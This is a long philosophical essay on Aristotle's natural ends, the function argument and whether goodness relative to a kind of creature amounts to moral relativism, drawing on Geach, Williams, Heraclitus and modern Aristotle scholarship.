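# Aristotle's natural ends, the good of each kind of creature, and the charge of relativism

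## Natural ends and goods relative to a kind

Aristotle held that what is good for a living thing depends on what kind of thing it is. A dog does well by eating, breeding and using its senses. A human being needs some of the same things and much more. In Aristotle's theory of nature, every plant and animal has an inner organisation that directs its growth and activity towards certain results, and those results determine what counts as doing well for a creature of its kind. Philosophers still defend versions of this theory because it seems to ground human virtue in facts about human beings. Critics suspect that it makes goodness relative in a way that should trouble anyone who thinks murder is simply wrong.

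### Nature, form and natural end

Aristotle's *Physics* begins its account of nature by contrasting things that exist by nature with things that people make. Animals, plants and simple materials such as earth and fire have within themselves a source of movement and rest, which is their nature. "Movement" here includes growing, shrinking and altering as well as changing place. A bed has no such source of its own. When someone drops it, it falls because of the wood it is made of.

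The earlier Greek thinker Antiphon identified the source with the material. He argued that if a buried bed rotted and put out a shoot, what came up would be wood, not a bed, and he concluded that the wood is the real nature and the bed-shape an accident. Aristotle allows that "nature" can mean the matter, but he thinks the word belongs more properly to the form, the organisation that makes a thing the kind of thing it is. Material that could become bone does not yet have the nature of bone. Human beings beget human beings, whereas beds do not beget beds. Growth is always growth into something, so we learn more about a seedling's nature from what it is growing towards than from what it started from. Form in this sense can be separated from the thing only in thought, so it is not a second object.

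Because growth has a direction, form brings with it the idea of a natural end (*telos*, plural *telē*), which is what a living thing's parts, growth and activities are for, given its nature. Plants send their roots down, for example, because roots are for taking in food, and in *De Anima (On the Soul)* Aristotle compares them to the mouths of animals. The plant does not plan this, but Aristotle thinks it absurd to deny an end merely because nobody can be seen deliberating. He remarks in the *Physics* that if the art of shipbuilding were in the timber, the timber would produce ships by nature. He also holds that an end has to be the best stage and not only the last, so he finds it ridiculous when a poet describes someone's death as the end for which he was born.

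A process with an end can fail to reach it. Aristotle explains malformed animals this way, comparing them to a slip in writing or a doctor's wrong dose. This idea turns a description of how things grow into a standard for judging them, and a good deal of later criticism is aimed at that step.

The remaining term is function (*ergon*), the characteristic activity of a kind of thing. The function of an eye is seeing. Aristotle suggests that if an eye were an animal, sight would be its soul, by which he means the form of a living body. An eye that has lost its sight is an eye in name only, like the eye of a statue. So anyone who knows what an eye is knows roughly what a good one would be like. Aristotle also asks what the function of a whole creature is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, he holds that the function of human beings is activity of the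 rational part of the soul, and that doing it well over a full life is flourishing (*eudaimonia*), the highest human good.

### How the standard shifts

A hare that moved at a tortoise's pace would be lame or ill, but a tortoise that moves at that pace is healthy. The slowness is a defect in the hare only because of its kind, the sort of living thing it is.

Aristotle observes that some animals have every sense and others only touch, while plants feed and grow without sensing anything. A hawk that cannot see has something wrong with it, but an oak, or an animal whose kind has only touch, lacks nothing by not seeing. So to judge whether a creature is defective, we need to know which abilities belong to its kind as well as which ones it has.

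In the *Physics*, Aristotle generalizes the point. He says that one way to explain something in nature is to show that it is better that way, "not without qualification, but with reference to the essential nature in each case". This remark is about how to explain natural things, so it leaves open whether he also believed in a goodness that does not depend on any kind.

In *De Anima*, "that for the sake of which" can mean either the end a thing achieves or the being that benefits. For example, seeing is the end of the eye, and the animal benefits from it.

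### Three uses of "good"

The word "good" has several uses. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) include "that is a good knife", "it is good for him to talk to her" and "it is good that you came". The knife is good of its kind, because it does well what knives are for. The conversation is good for him, meaning that it benefits him. The third sentence mentions neither a kind nor a beneficiary, and many philosophers take it to ascribe goodness *simpliciter*, or absolute good, which is not relative to either.

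A tapeworm in perfect condition is good of its kind but bad for the dog that carries it. Whether it is good absolutely that tapeworms exist is a further question. In Aristotle's living things, being good of a kind and being good for a creature are closely connected, since an eye that sees well is a good eye and also helps its owner. But they don't always coincide, since bearing a large litter may be what a healthy bitch does and still wear her out. I use "kind-relative good" for both what is good of a kind and what is good for a creature. It means something that is good for, or in, members of one kind but need not be for members of another.

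Philosophers disagree about whether "good" or "good for" is the basic use. In 1903 G. E. Moore took absolute goodness as fundamental and could hardly make sense of "good for Jack" except as meaning that something Jack has is good, or that his having it is good. Philippa Foot, who later led the revival of Aristotle's view, argued instead that talk of what is simply good is shorthand for what is good for some person the speaker has not mentioned. Richard Kraut and Christine Korsgaard hold that nothing can be good without being good for someone. Abma observes in *Good-For and Good-Simpliciter* that much of this debate consists of attempts to show that one of the two concepts is defective. The debate matters to Aristotelians because, if absolute goodness makes no sense, nobody can step outside all the kinds and ask whether the good of a particular kind is itself a good thing.

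The classic argument against absolute goodness is about the logic of the word "good". In *Good and Evil* (1956), the British philosopher Peter Geach distinguishes two sorts of adjective. "That is a red car" splits into "that is red" and "that is a car". "That is a big flea" does not split this way, because a flea is an animal, so a big flea would then be a big animal. Geach calls adjectives like "red" predicative and adjectives like "big" attributive, and he puts "good" with "big". Suppose I can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Between us we know that it is a red car. But nobody could find out that something is a good car by learning separately that it is good and that it is a car.

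Geach concludes that nothing is just good or bad, only a good or bad so-and-so, and that the listener has to supply the noun when it is missing. "Seggie is good", said of a man, normally means that Seggie is a good man, though in the right conversation it might mean that he is a good deer-stalker. The choice of noun matters because every creature falls under many. One greyhound is a dog, a pet and a racer, and it may be a good dog and a bad racer. It would still be the same animal if it stopped racing, but not if it stopped being a dog. Geach's point about names and Aristotle's point about natures both give priority to the noun for what the individual is.

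The features of a good knife have nothing in common with those of a good stomach, but Geach argues that "good" still has a fixed meaning and does not merely express approval. He compares it to "the square of". We square 2 by multiplying it by 2 and 3 by multiplying it by 3, so no one multiplier works for every number. Yet the phrase is not ambiguous, and every number has exactly one square. In the same way, the noun that "good" describes fixes the standard, which does not depend on anyone's tastes.

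The argument has limits. Geach grants that the step from "man" to "good man" is much harder than the others, though he thinks philosophers can make it. People know what knives are for because people make them to cut. "Good" and "bad" also sometimes seem not to depend on a noun. Someone can call a nerve gas evil while admitting that it is excellent as nerve gas. Geach says that Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good or bad act by the killers, but that it is senseless to ask whether it was a good or bad *event*. Relatively few philosophers have agreed with him on this. His more modest point, that the noun usually sets the standard, is secure enough, and Aristotle's account of living things depends most on that point.

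### Relational facts and moral relativism

Chocolate poisons dogs but, in ordinary amounts, does people no harm, because dogs break down theobromine, a stimulant in cocoa, much more slowly than we do. Whether chocolate is poisonous therefore depends on the creature and the dose, but once those are specified, the answer is the same whoever judges it. Its toxicity to dogs is a relational fact, meaning one that holds between two things. Enough chocolate will make a dog sick even if its owner and all the neighbours believe it is safe.

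Moral relativism is a different sort of claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* defines its usual form as the view that the truth or justification of moral judgements is not absolute but relative to the moral standard of some person or group. On this view, "it is wrong to lend money at interest" might be true by one society's standards and false by another's, even if the lender, the borrower and the loan are the same. A rough test for telling the two sorts of claim apart is to vary only the standards of whoever is judging, keeping the creature and its circumstances fixed. The relativist's moral truth may then change, but the fact about chocolate does not.

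The border between relativism and kind-relative good is less tidy than the test suggests. Baghramian and Carter (2025), writing on relativism in general, include views on which things have certain properties "not simpliciter, but only relative" to something else. By that phrase alone, kind-relative good would count as relativism, and so would the view that a substance is poisonous only relative to a kind of creature. But they also describe relativism, more loosely, as making right and wrong the products of differing conventions and frameworks of assessment. What is good for a dog depends partly on its digestion, which is not a convention.

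The harder case comes from *What Is Moral Relativism?* by Gilbert Harman, a prominent defender of relativism. Harman distinguishes claims about what moral judgements mean and what makes them true from normative moral relativism, the claim that different people can be subject to different ultimate moral demands. This claim is about agents and does not mention the judge. If two kinds of rational creature had different natures, and their natures gave them different ultimate demands, the result would look much like Harman's normative relativism, even though every statement about those demands was true for everyone. Harman has people in mind, however, and on Aristotle's account all people share one nature. The dispute over Aristotle is about whether his view is more like the fact about chocolate or the relativist's morality.

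Aristotle's predecessors had already noticed that what is good for one kind of creature can be bad for another, but they disagreed about what to make of it. Heraclitus (around 500 BC) called the sea the purest and the most polluted water, because it keeps fish alive but is undrinkable and deadly to humans. He also said that donkeys would choose refuse over gold and that pigs enjoy mud more than clean water. Feldman (2025), in *Human-Relative Values as Epistemic Challenge in Heraclitus*, traces each preference to the animal's constitution. Pigs, for example, sweat poorly, and mud keeps them cool because it dries more slowly than water. Some scholars think Heraclitus meant that the sea really has both opposite qualities. Others think he was mocking human values, which on this reading express our nature just as a pig's tastes express a pig's, and are no guide to what is really valuable. Feldman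 combines the two readings and thinks the sayings should ultimately make us doubt whether we grasp the true character of things at all.

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates asks whether good things are those that benefit human beings. Protagoras replies that some things benefit only horses, or cattle, or dogs, or trees. He says that dung is good for a plant's roots but ruins its young shoots. Olive oil, he adds, harms plants and the hair of every animal except humans, whose hair and skin it helps, yet it is so harmful inside the body that doctors allow the sick only a trace of it in their food. The oil example shows that what is good can also vary within one kind, depending on the amount and on whether it is used outside or inside the body. Plato elsewhere credits Protagoras with the famous relativist slogan that man is the measure of all things. The speech about oil and dung doesn't support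 that slogan, because dung will ruin the shoots whatever the gardener thinks.

Most people accept that dung, oil and chocolate are good only relative to a kind of creature, but they are more troubled by the same claim about murder. *Aristotelian Relativism* (2011), a blog post, imagines a species whose natural ends are the reverse of ours, so that killing would be good for its members. When Aristotle ties the good of each creature to the natural ends of its kind, is he stating a relational fact, true for everyone, about what that creature needs to live well, or is he making right and wrong relative in a sense that would leave us unable to say that such a species does anything wrong?

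## How Aristotle finds the ends of a dog and a human being

Aristotle never sets out the good of a dog or a procedure for finding a creature's ends, so readers have to piece his method together from works on different subjects. The *Physics* explains what it is for something to happen by nature and for an end. *De Anima* sorts living things by what they can do. The *Nicomachean Ethics*, his main work on how to live, uses that sorting to say what the human good is. Scholars disagree about how closely the three works are connected. The dog is a useful test case because a general method for finding natural ends has to work for more than human beings.

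### What a creature does of itself

In the *Physics*, Aristotle says that a thing's nature is a source of change inside it, and that this source must belong to the thing because of what it is and not by accident. When a doctor cures himself, the source of the cure is inside the patient. But he does not have medical skill because he is a patient, so his recovery is partly a product of skill rather than nature.

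This gives a first way of sorting what a dog does. A dog that walks on its hind legs for an audience does so because someone trained it, and the end is the trainer's. A puppy sucks and grows without being taught. Aristotle also says that natural processes reach the same result unless something interferes, so a dog kept chained in a shed all its life is poor evidence of how dogs live. His account does not require most attempts to succeed, since most acorns rot or get eaten, but any that grow become oaks.

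### Teeth, rain and coincidence

A dog has sharp front teeth for tearing and broader back teeth for crushing. In *Physics* II.8 Aristotle considers whether teeth have those shapes so that the animal can eat, or whether the animal can eat because its teeth happen to have those shapes. He rejects the second view, but first sets out the case for it. On that view, rain does not fall in order to make the corn grow. Vapour rises, cools, turns to water and comes down, and the corn then grows. If the same rain rots a farmer's crop on the threshing floor, nobody thinks it fell for that purpose. Teeth might likewise come up in their present shapes by necessity, and animals whose parts happened to fit together would survive while the others died out. Empedocles, a philosopher of the fifth century BC, told such a story about oxen with human faces, and modern readers often compare it with natural selection.

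Aristotle replies that teeth come up in the same way always or nearly always, and that coincidences are not so regular. People call heavy rain in high summer a coincidence, but not rain in winter. He then assumes that such things happen either by coincidence or for an end, and concludes that teeth come up for an end. He supports this by comparing nature to craft, where each step is for the sake of the finished thing, and by pointing to animals that cannot be deliberating. People wonder whether intelligence guides swallows when they build nests and spiders when they spin webs, but they hardly wonder this about plants, which grow leaves to shade their fruit.

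The weak premise is that whatever happens must be either a coincidence or for an end. Something may happen regularly, from physical causes, without being *for* anything. Aristotle himself treats bile as a mere residue in *Parts of Animals*, where he warns against looking for a purpose in everything, and he suggests in the *Metaphysics* that an eclipse may have no end. Taken literally, the argument would also prove that winter rain falls for an end. Some scholars, including David Furley, accept that Aristotle believed this. Others think he mentions winter rain only to show what people mean by a coincidence.

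The premise is more plausible if it covers only results that are both regular and useful to the creature. It is hard to believe that litter after litter of puppies gets working teeth by luck. But if offspring take after their parents, Empedocles needed that luck only once. Gelber's *Teleological Perspectives in Aristotle's Biology* explains how Aristotle answers him. Empedocles had said that animals have a segmented backbone because it happened to be broken by twisting as the animal formed. Aristotle objects that the seed must already have had the potential for such a backbone, because it came from a parent with one. This is a good answer if there have always been dogs, as Aristotle believed.

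On one influential reading of Aristotle, a process is for an end when it realizes a potential for just that result, as an acorn's growth realizes its potential to be an oak. On another, an end helps to explain a process because the end is good. Gelber rules out the ideas that the adult dog acts backwards in time to make the puppy grow and that a god assigned dogs their purposes.

The choice between these readings affects the rest of the method. If an end is only what a seed has the potential to become, we can find a creature's end and still ask whether reaching it is any good. If an end is good by definition, regularity alone cannot show that there is one. *Happiness as a Natural and Ethical Goal in Aristotle* (Henchey 2016) argues that Aristotle's ends both explain what an animal does and supply the standard for judging how well it does. That seems right as an account of what Aristotle believed,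 but the argument about teeth supports the first claim better than the second.

### From the teeth to the dog

In *Parts of Animals*, Aristotle reasons that since each part of the body exists for some activity, the whole body exists for a complex activity of its own. Cagnoli Fiecconi notes in *Elements of biology in Aristotle's political science* that this looks like a simple fallacy, since a house with a wooden roof need not be a wooden house. Similarly, teeth could be for eating without the dog being for anything. But the activity of a part, unlike the material of a roof, depends on the whole for its purpose. A dog's eye registers colours so that the dog can recognize food or a mate, and nobody could say what the eye is for without some idea of how the dog lives. On this defence, any account of the parts already includes the life of the whole animal. The dog's end is then simply to live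 a dog's life, and the remaining task is to say what that life consists of.

In *De Anima*, Aristotle says that to understand a capacity, we should look first at the things it deals with and then at what it does, so an account of feeding begins with food. He then arranges the capacities in a series. Plants can only feed themselves, grow and reproduce, while animals also have at least the sense of touch. Anything with a sense can feel pleasure and pain, and therefore has desires. Some animals can also move from place to place. A few living things can think as well, including human beings and "possibly another order like man or superior to him".

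The order of the soul's powers matters more than the list of them. Aristotle compares the powers to geometrical figures. A square potentially contains a triangle, because a diagonal divides it into two triangles, and in the same way the power to perceive presupposes the power to feed. He thinks it absurd to settle for one general definition of soul, just as we learn little about squares from a definition that fits every figure. We should ask what the soul of a plant, an animal or a human being is in particular. A dog feeds as a creature that can smell its food and walk to it, so its ends are not simply a plant's ends with others added.

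Some scholars doubt that this biology has much to do with Aristotle's ethics, and Henchey discusses two prominent ones. Julia Annas holds that Aristotle's studies of animals explain how their parts suit their ends but set no end for the whole organism. Martha Nussbaum also denies that he supports his view of the human good by assigning functions to whole animals. But in *De Anima* Aristotle says that the soul is the end of the living body, and the soul belongs to the whole animal. Monte Ransome Johnson's *Aristotle on Teleology* (2005) quotes a passage from *Generation of Animals* in which Aristotle assigns functions to whole animals, saying that reproduction is not their only one because they also share in perception, which is a kind of knowing.

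### The function argument

Aristotle gives an explicit argument for the end of human beings. In Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that everyone agrees that the highest good is flourishing, but that this is not very informative without an account of what flourishing is. He thinks finding the function of a human being might help provide one.

1. When something has a function, its good and its doing well lie in that function. This holds for a flute-player or a sculptor.
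2. Human beings have a function. It would be strange if carpenters and tanners had one and human beings had none, or if eyes, hands and feet had one and the whole person did not.
3. The function of human beings must be peculiar to them.
4. Feeding and growing are not peculiar to them, because plants do both. Nor is perceiving, which horses, oxen and all other animals share.
5. What remains is an active life of the part of the soul that has reason. So the human function is activity of the soul that follows reason or involves it.
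6. A good member of a kind has the same function as any other member, and performs it well. A lyre-player plays the lyre, and a good lyre-player plays it well.
7. An activity goes well when it accords with the excellence, or virtue, that belongs to it.
8. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, and if there are several virtues, in accordance with the best and most complete. It also has to fill a complete life, since one swallow does not make a summer.

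Aristotle puts the second step as a pair of questions, which prove little. People invented the job of carpentry, but nobody invented human beings to do a job. Cagnoli Fiecconi thinks Aristotle expects his readers to grant that human beings have a function and wants to find out what it is. A reader who accepts his earlier account of living things has a better reason to grant this, because in that account a function is only a characteristic activity.

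In the fifth step, "reason" covers both the part of the soul that thinks and a part that cannot think but can listen to reason, as a child can listen to a parent. The second part includes desires and feelings such as hunger, anger and fear. This is why Aristotle's list of virtues includes courage and temperance as well as wisdom. Feeling fear in a way that makes sense, for example, is part of living by reason.

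### Why the shared ends drop out

The third and fourth steps make it hard to treat the dog and the human being alike. Aristotle counts eating, reproducing and perceiving among a dog's ends, but when he looks for the human function, he sets these activities aside because other creatures share them. Dogs share them with other creatures too, since oaks feed and reproduce in their own way, and oxen see and hear. If a function had to be peculiar to one species, a dog's function would be whatever distinguishes it from a wolf, which can hardly be the purpose of its life.

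Even in the human case, "peculiar" cannot mean quite "shared with nothing else". Aristotle leaves room in *De Anima* for other beings that think, and he believed that the gods do. If sharing an activity were enough to rule it out, reason would be ruled out along with eating. Cagnoli Fiecconi offers a better reading. Aristotle has three basic sorts of living thing in view, each defined by a capacity: plants feed and grow, animals perceive, and human beings reason. He is asking which of these three activities is ours, rather than searching everything people do for something nobody else does. For a dog, the answer to the same question is a life of perception.

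On this reading, the shared activities are still ends. Aristotle nowhere says that eating is not good for human beings, but he denies that living well as a human being consists in eating. A dog's good likewise includes digestion but does not consist in it.

It is less clear how the ends of a dog fit together. Cagnoli Fiecconi takes a dog's seeing to serve feeding and reproduction. Henchey holds the opposite view, that an animal's other functions serve its perceptual life, because Aristotle thinks every organism aims at the best life open to its kind and not merely at staying alive. Aristotle's remarks give some support to both views. In *On Sense*, he says that smell, hearing and sight keep animals alive by helping them find food and avoid danger. Near the end of *De Anima*, however, he says that animals need touch in order to exist and the other senses in order to live well. The two claims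 can both be true, since a dog that tracks a hare by scent is using its senses to get food, and tracking is also part of living well as a dog.

### Dog and human being, capacity by capacity

Food keeps a living thing in being as the kind of thing it is. Aristotle notes in *De Anima* that a fire grows as long as it has fuel, whereas every living thing has a limit to its size. As far as feeding and growth go, a good dog eats what suits it, reaches its proper size and stays healthy. The same is true of a person, but a person also decides how much to eat, in what company, and whether to leave some for others. Aristotle calls getting such things right temperance, which in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics* concerns only the pleasures of touch and taste that people share with other animals. A greedy person has a vice, but a dog that gorges itself until it is sick does not, because in Aristotle's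 view nonhuman animals have neither vice nor virtue.

**Reproduction.** Aristotle calls producing another like itself the most natural act of any mature and undamaged living thing, and a way for a mortal creature to share in the eternal as far as it can. A healthy bitch bears puppies and suckles them. Human parents also have to bring their children up, which for Aristotle means forming their characters. He says later in the *Ethics* that men and women live together to have children and for the other purposes of life, and that a marriage can be a friendship based on virtue. When he calls flourishing self-sufficient, he means sufficient for a person together with parents, children, a wife, friends and fellow citizens, not for someone living alone.

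**Perception.** Aristotle thinks that a dog takes no pleasure in the scent of a hare, only in eating it. The scent tells the dog that the hare is there. In the same way, a lion that seems to enjoy the lowing of an ox is really looking forward to a meal. This may be doubted, since dogs eagerly sniff things they don't mean to eat, and Aristotle gives no evidence beyond the examples. But his contrast with human beings does not depend on the claim being strictly true, because people clearly enjoy music and pictures for their own sake. In *On Sense* he says that in animals with intelligence the senses serve a higher perfection, because they bring in the many distinctions from which knowledge grows. He thinks sight is more useful for the needs of life, but hearing does more for intelligence, because people learn through speech. A keen nose matters much less to being a good human being than to being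 a good dog, but a good human being needs to notice things that no dog could, such as a friend's embarrassment.

A dog that smells a hare wants it and runs after it. Aristotle counts this as voluntary but denies that animals make choices, because choice comes from deliberation. A person can want the hare, remember that it belongs to a neighbour, and stay put. Dogs and people also have temperaments. In the *History of Animals*, Aristotle describes dogs as spirited and affectionate, and elsewhere he traces such traits partly to the blood, thinking that hot blood makes for courage. Cagnoli Fiecconi explains that Aristotle calls these traits "natural virtues" and finds them in children as well as animals. A spirited dog is a good dog, at least for some purposes, but a spirited child has only the beginnings of courage, because natural virtues without understanding do harm. Aristotle compares someone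 who has them without understanding to a strong body that moves without sight and falls heavily.

At the opening of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle says that animals with both memory and hearing can learn from a teacher, while bees, which he thought were deaf, are intelligent but unteachable. Dogs plainly can be taught. But he says that other animals live by appearances and memories and have little connected experience, while human beings also live by art and reasoning. A dog may remember that a certain man kicks, but a person can also work out why he kicks, whether someone should stop him, and how to do so fairly. In the *Politics*, Aristotle similarly contrasts voice with speech. Animals use their voices to signal pain and pleasure, but speech can also express what is useful or harmful, and therefore what is just or unjust.

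Reason therefore adds an item to the list and also changes how a human being does everything else on it. Perception does something similar in the dog, which can enjoy its food, whereas an oak takes in water and enjoys nothing. So the human good is not a dog's good plus philosophy, since a person who ate and bred exactly as a healthy dog does would be doing even those things badly.

It also explains Aristotle's remark that it is natural not to call an ox, a horse or any other animal happy, because none of them can share in the kind of activity he has described. "Happy" here translates *eudaimōn*, flourishing, so he does not mean that oxen are miserable, or that one ox cannot do better than another. A dog can have everything that is good for a dog and still not have *eudaimonia*. He says the same of boys, who are too young for such acts, and thinks that people who call a boy happy are congratulating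 him on his prospects.

### Is a good human being well off?

The function argument moves from what a good human being does to what is good for a human being, and in 1957 Peter Glassen objected that these are different things. A sharp knife is a good knife, but being sharp doesn't benefit the knife. A good flute-player may be poor and lonely, and might have been better off as a tanner. Boise State University's *The Function Argument* (2021), a teaching handout, states the first premise as a claim about "the good, for x". Aristotle's wording is vaguer. He says that the good and the "well" of a flute-player seem to lie in the function, and his examples support only the claim that a good flute-player is one who plays well.

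Aristotle's defenders reply that knives and flute-players are the wrong comparison. A knife has no interests, and a flute-player's interests are those of a human being, who could give up the flute but could not give up being human and carry on as something else. Jennifer Whiting defended the argument along these lines in 1988, holding that what benefits a thing depends on what it essentially is. Johnson's reading of Aristotle's biology supports her. Aristotle distinguishes two senses of "that for the sake of which", the aim and the beneficiary, and Johnson stresses that they go together in living things, as when roots aim at nutrition and the plant benefits. The ends of tools, by contrast, benefit whoever uses them.

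The reply works well for eyes, teeth and health. It is weaker for reproduction, where the obvious beneficiaries are the puppies. Johnson insists that Aristotle takes the beneficiary to be the individual organism, but that is hard to defend when a litter has worn out its mother.

Human virtue raises the same difficulty more sharply. Aristotle admits in Book III of the *Ethics* that a brave man who faces death in battle has more to lose than other people, because his life is more worth living, and that he knows it. Later Aristotle says that such a person would choose one great and fine action over many trivial ones, though not everyone would make that choice. Aristotle has shown that a creature's good depends on its kind, so nobody could work out what benefits a dog or a person while ignoring what dogs and people are. But he has not shown that every act of a good human being leaves that person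 better off, and on his own account of courage, a brave act may not.

A review of Bernard Williams's work on ethics in The New York Review of Books describes Williams's Aristotle as starting from a person's concern that his life as a whole should be worth living. Aristotle is addressing someone with that concern, who is already asking what is good for him. Aristotle uses the function argument to show him where to look for the answer.

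### What else is peculiar to human beings

Williams also made the best-known objection to the third step in *Morality* (1972), where he criticized picking out what is peculiar to human beings and building a morality on it. People are also peculiar in making fire, having sex at any season, ruining their surroundings and killing things for fun. Someone without a preconceived view could just as well conclude that a good human being lights as many fires as possible. Williams did accept standards that come from what a thing is. Lecture notes from Pomona College give his examples of a good clock, which tells the time accurately, and a good cricketer, who has the skills that cricket requires.

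This objection is unanswerable if Aristotle was looking for what is peculiar to human beings, but he probably was not. If he was choosing among the capacities that define the basic kinds of living thing, lighting fires was never a candidate. Several items on Williams's list are also things that people do by reasoning. A person who makes fire has worked out how, and a person who kills for fun has formed a plan and carried it out. These activities are examples of the human function, performed well or badly, rather than alternatives to it. The sixth and seventh steps of the argument separate the good performances from the bad.

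Williams anticipated this reply. If it is distinctive of human beings to use intelligence and tools to change their surroundings, he wrote, it is just as distinctive of them to use intelligence to get their own way and tools to destroy other people. A clever poisoner reasons well, though Aristotle would deny it. He distinguishes practical wisdom, the virtue of reasoning about how to act, from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. He holds that cleverness with a bad goal is only villainy, and that nobody can be practically wise without being good. The distinction is sensible, but it presupposes that the poisoner's goal is bad, and none of the eight steps establishes that.

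The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that readers have long complained that the argument is too general to show that people need justice, courage and temperance. Aristotle himself calls it an outline to be filled in later. There are two interpretations of how he fills it in. On the first, he thinks that people learn to love just actions as children and that no argument could replace this upbringing, which is why he says his students must already have good habits. On the second, a good upbringing is only a starting point, like a biologist's first observations, and the later books explain what makes justice and the other virtues worth having. The second interpretation gives him a reply to the poisoner, but the reply depends on what he says about justice, and the premise that human beings are rational animals does not provide it.

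## Whether Aristotle thought all goodness is relative to a kind

Every standard described so far applies to a single kind. Aristotle might have thought that nothing is good except in or for some kind of creature. But he says that the stars are better than human beings, and he ranks human beings above other animals. These comparisons are hard to make sense of if every standard is internal to a kind. Scholars have argued for decades about which of these ideas to reject or reinterpret, and some think the two are compatible.

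### People, fish and donkeys

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separates philosophical wisdom, which is knowledge of the highest things, from practical wisdom. He says that white and straight are the same everywhere, but what is healthy or good differs for people and for fish. Practical wisdom therefore varies from one kind of creature to another, and people even credit some animals with it when they show foresight about their own lives. If looking after one's own interests counted as philosophical wisdom, there would be a separate philosophical wisdom for every species, just as no single art of medicine treats all living things.

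Aristotle makes a similar point about pleasure in Book X. Each kind of animal has its own pleasure, as it has its own function, and the horse, the dog and the human being enjoy different things. He quotes Heraclitus's saying about donkeys and gold, and explains that donkeys find food more pleasant than gold. Human pleasures also vary from person to person, but Aristotle makes the good person the measure of what is really pleasant, just as he trusts a healthy man over a man with a fever about what tastes sweet. So he can let the good vary between kinds and still hold everyone within a kind to one standard.

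Aristotle's longest attack on the idea of a single goodness comes in Book I, where he argues against his teacher, Plato. Plato held that all good things are good because of one Form, the Good itself, which exists apart from them. Aristotle objects that people call things of every basic sort good, such as a god, a virtue, a moderate amount and the right moment, and that these share no single feature. If they did, a single science would study it, but generalship studies the right moment in war and medicine the right moment in illness. He adds that snow and white lead are white in the same sense, whereas honour, wisdom and pleasure are each good for a different reason. Finally, he argues that the Form would be useless, since a doctor studies human health, and perhaps only the health of the patient in the room, rather than the Good or health in general.

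These arguments show that "good" does not pick out the same feature in every use, but its uses may still be connected in some other way. Aristotle says that good things do not seem to share a name by chance. He asks whether they all come from one thing, all contribute to one thing, or are alike only by analogy, as sight is to the body what reason is to the soul. He leaves the question to another branch of philosophy and never clearly returns to it.

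### The case for goodness only within a kind

Many modern scholars conclude that, for Aristotle, the good of each kind is good for that kind and nothing more. Much of their evidence comes from his biology. *Aristotle's Cosmological Ethics* (Comay del Junco 2020) rejects their conclusion but illustrates the point with antlers. Aristotle says that deer have antlers for defence. Birds may perch on them, but that does not help explain why deer have them, because the explanation must mention something good for deer. Lindsay Judson calls this rule, which Aristotle states in *Physics* II.7, his "teleological axiom". In 1978 Martha Nussbaum concluded that Aristotle rejects any scheme of nature in which the activities of some species serve the ends of others.

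Lauzon (2023), in *Instrumental Relations in Aristotle's Intrinsic Teleology*, explains how the parts of this view support each other. The end of a tadpole's development is the mature life of a frog. Reaching that end is worthwhile in itself, not because frogs are useful to somebody, so the frog is also the beneficiary. Johnson similarly contrasts the uses people find for plants and animals, which are valuable only as means, with the creatures' own natural ends, which are valuable in themselves. This makes Aristotle's view attractive to anyone who doubts that the world exists for human beings.

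Allan Gotthelf gave the view a theoretical basis by arguing that Aristotle explains what an end is without first assuming that anything is good. Aristotle opens the *Nicomachean Ethics* by describing the good as what everything aims at, and his function argument starts from what human beings do and works towards their good. If to be good is just to be the end of some nature or to contribute to that end, a creature's goodness can only be its success in reaching its own end, and it makes no sense to ask whether that end is itself good.

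Comay del Junco thinks that Gotthelf has shown less than this. When Aristotle refuses to count death as the end of life, he reasons in the other direction, from what is good to what is an end. She suggests that he uses each idea as evidence for the other, inferring a thing's good from its function and identifying its end from what is good. Neither inference shows whether the end explains the good or the good explains the end.

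Another argument concerns the meaning of "good". In the *Topics*, a handbook on reasoning, Aristotle says that a sharp taste and a sharp sound are not equally sharp, and neither is sharper than the other, because "sharp" means something different in each case. If "good" also changes its meaning between people and fish, then "people are better than fish" makes no more sense than "this cheddar is sharper than F sharp", to use Comay del Junco's example.

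Readers who accept this case still have to deal with the passages where Aristotle ranks kinds. In 1986 Nussbaum took them as signs that Plato's ethics still had a hold on Aristotle's imagination. Catherine Osborne has suggested that his claims of human superiority echo popular prejudice, and Christopher Shields thinks that Aristotle has simply created a problem for himself.

Even without the rankings, the argument has a gap. The good indisputably differs from kind to kind, but it does not follow that its being good consists in its relation to the kind. A doctor may prescribe rest to one patient and exercise to another, and both prescriptions may be good for the same reason. To show that all goodness is relative to a kind, these readers need to rule out a common reason like this, and the passages about fish and donkeys do not rule it out.

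### Where Aristotle ranks kinds

In the chapter about people and fish, Aristotle also ranks man against other things. He says it would be strange to regard politics or practical wisdom as the best knowledge, since man is not the best thing in the world. Someone might reply that man is at least the best of the animals, but Aristotle says this makes no difference, because other things, most obviously the heavenly bodies, are "much more divine" than man. He neither accepts nor rejects the claim about animals here. But the claim about the heavens is his own, and it is difficult to dismiss as a popular saying, because his conclusion depends on it. He concludes that philosophical wisdom is better than practical wisdom because it has better objects.

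The rankings are also difficult to attribute to Aristotle's youth. Comay del Junco (2022), in *Aristotle on Comparison*, points out that *Parts of Animals*, which most scholars date late, includes such a ranking. There Aristotle recommends studying plants and animals, though he admits they are less honourable and divine than the stars. He says we know them better because we live among them.

The most direct statement comes from Book VII of his other main work on ethics, the *Eudemian Ethics*. Aristotle there counts human beings among the things that are good by nature. He says that the virtue of such a thing is absolutely good, while the virtue of a thing that is not good by nature is good only for that thing. Baker (2017), in *The Metaphysics of Goodness in the Ethics of Aristotle*, takes this passage to mean that every virtue is good relative to its kind, and that some virtues, including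 ours, are also absolutely good.

A defender of the kind-relative reading could answer that "simply good" means good for a creature in proper condition, which is still good *for* something. Earlier in the same chapter, Aristotle explains that what is good for a healthy body is good for the body without qualification, whereas surgery and drugs are good only for the sick. But this does not fully explain the later passage, because Aristotle is no longer comparing healthy and sick members of one kind. He says that human beings as such are good, and he cannot mean merely that they are good at being human.

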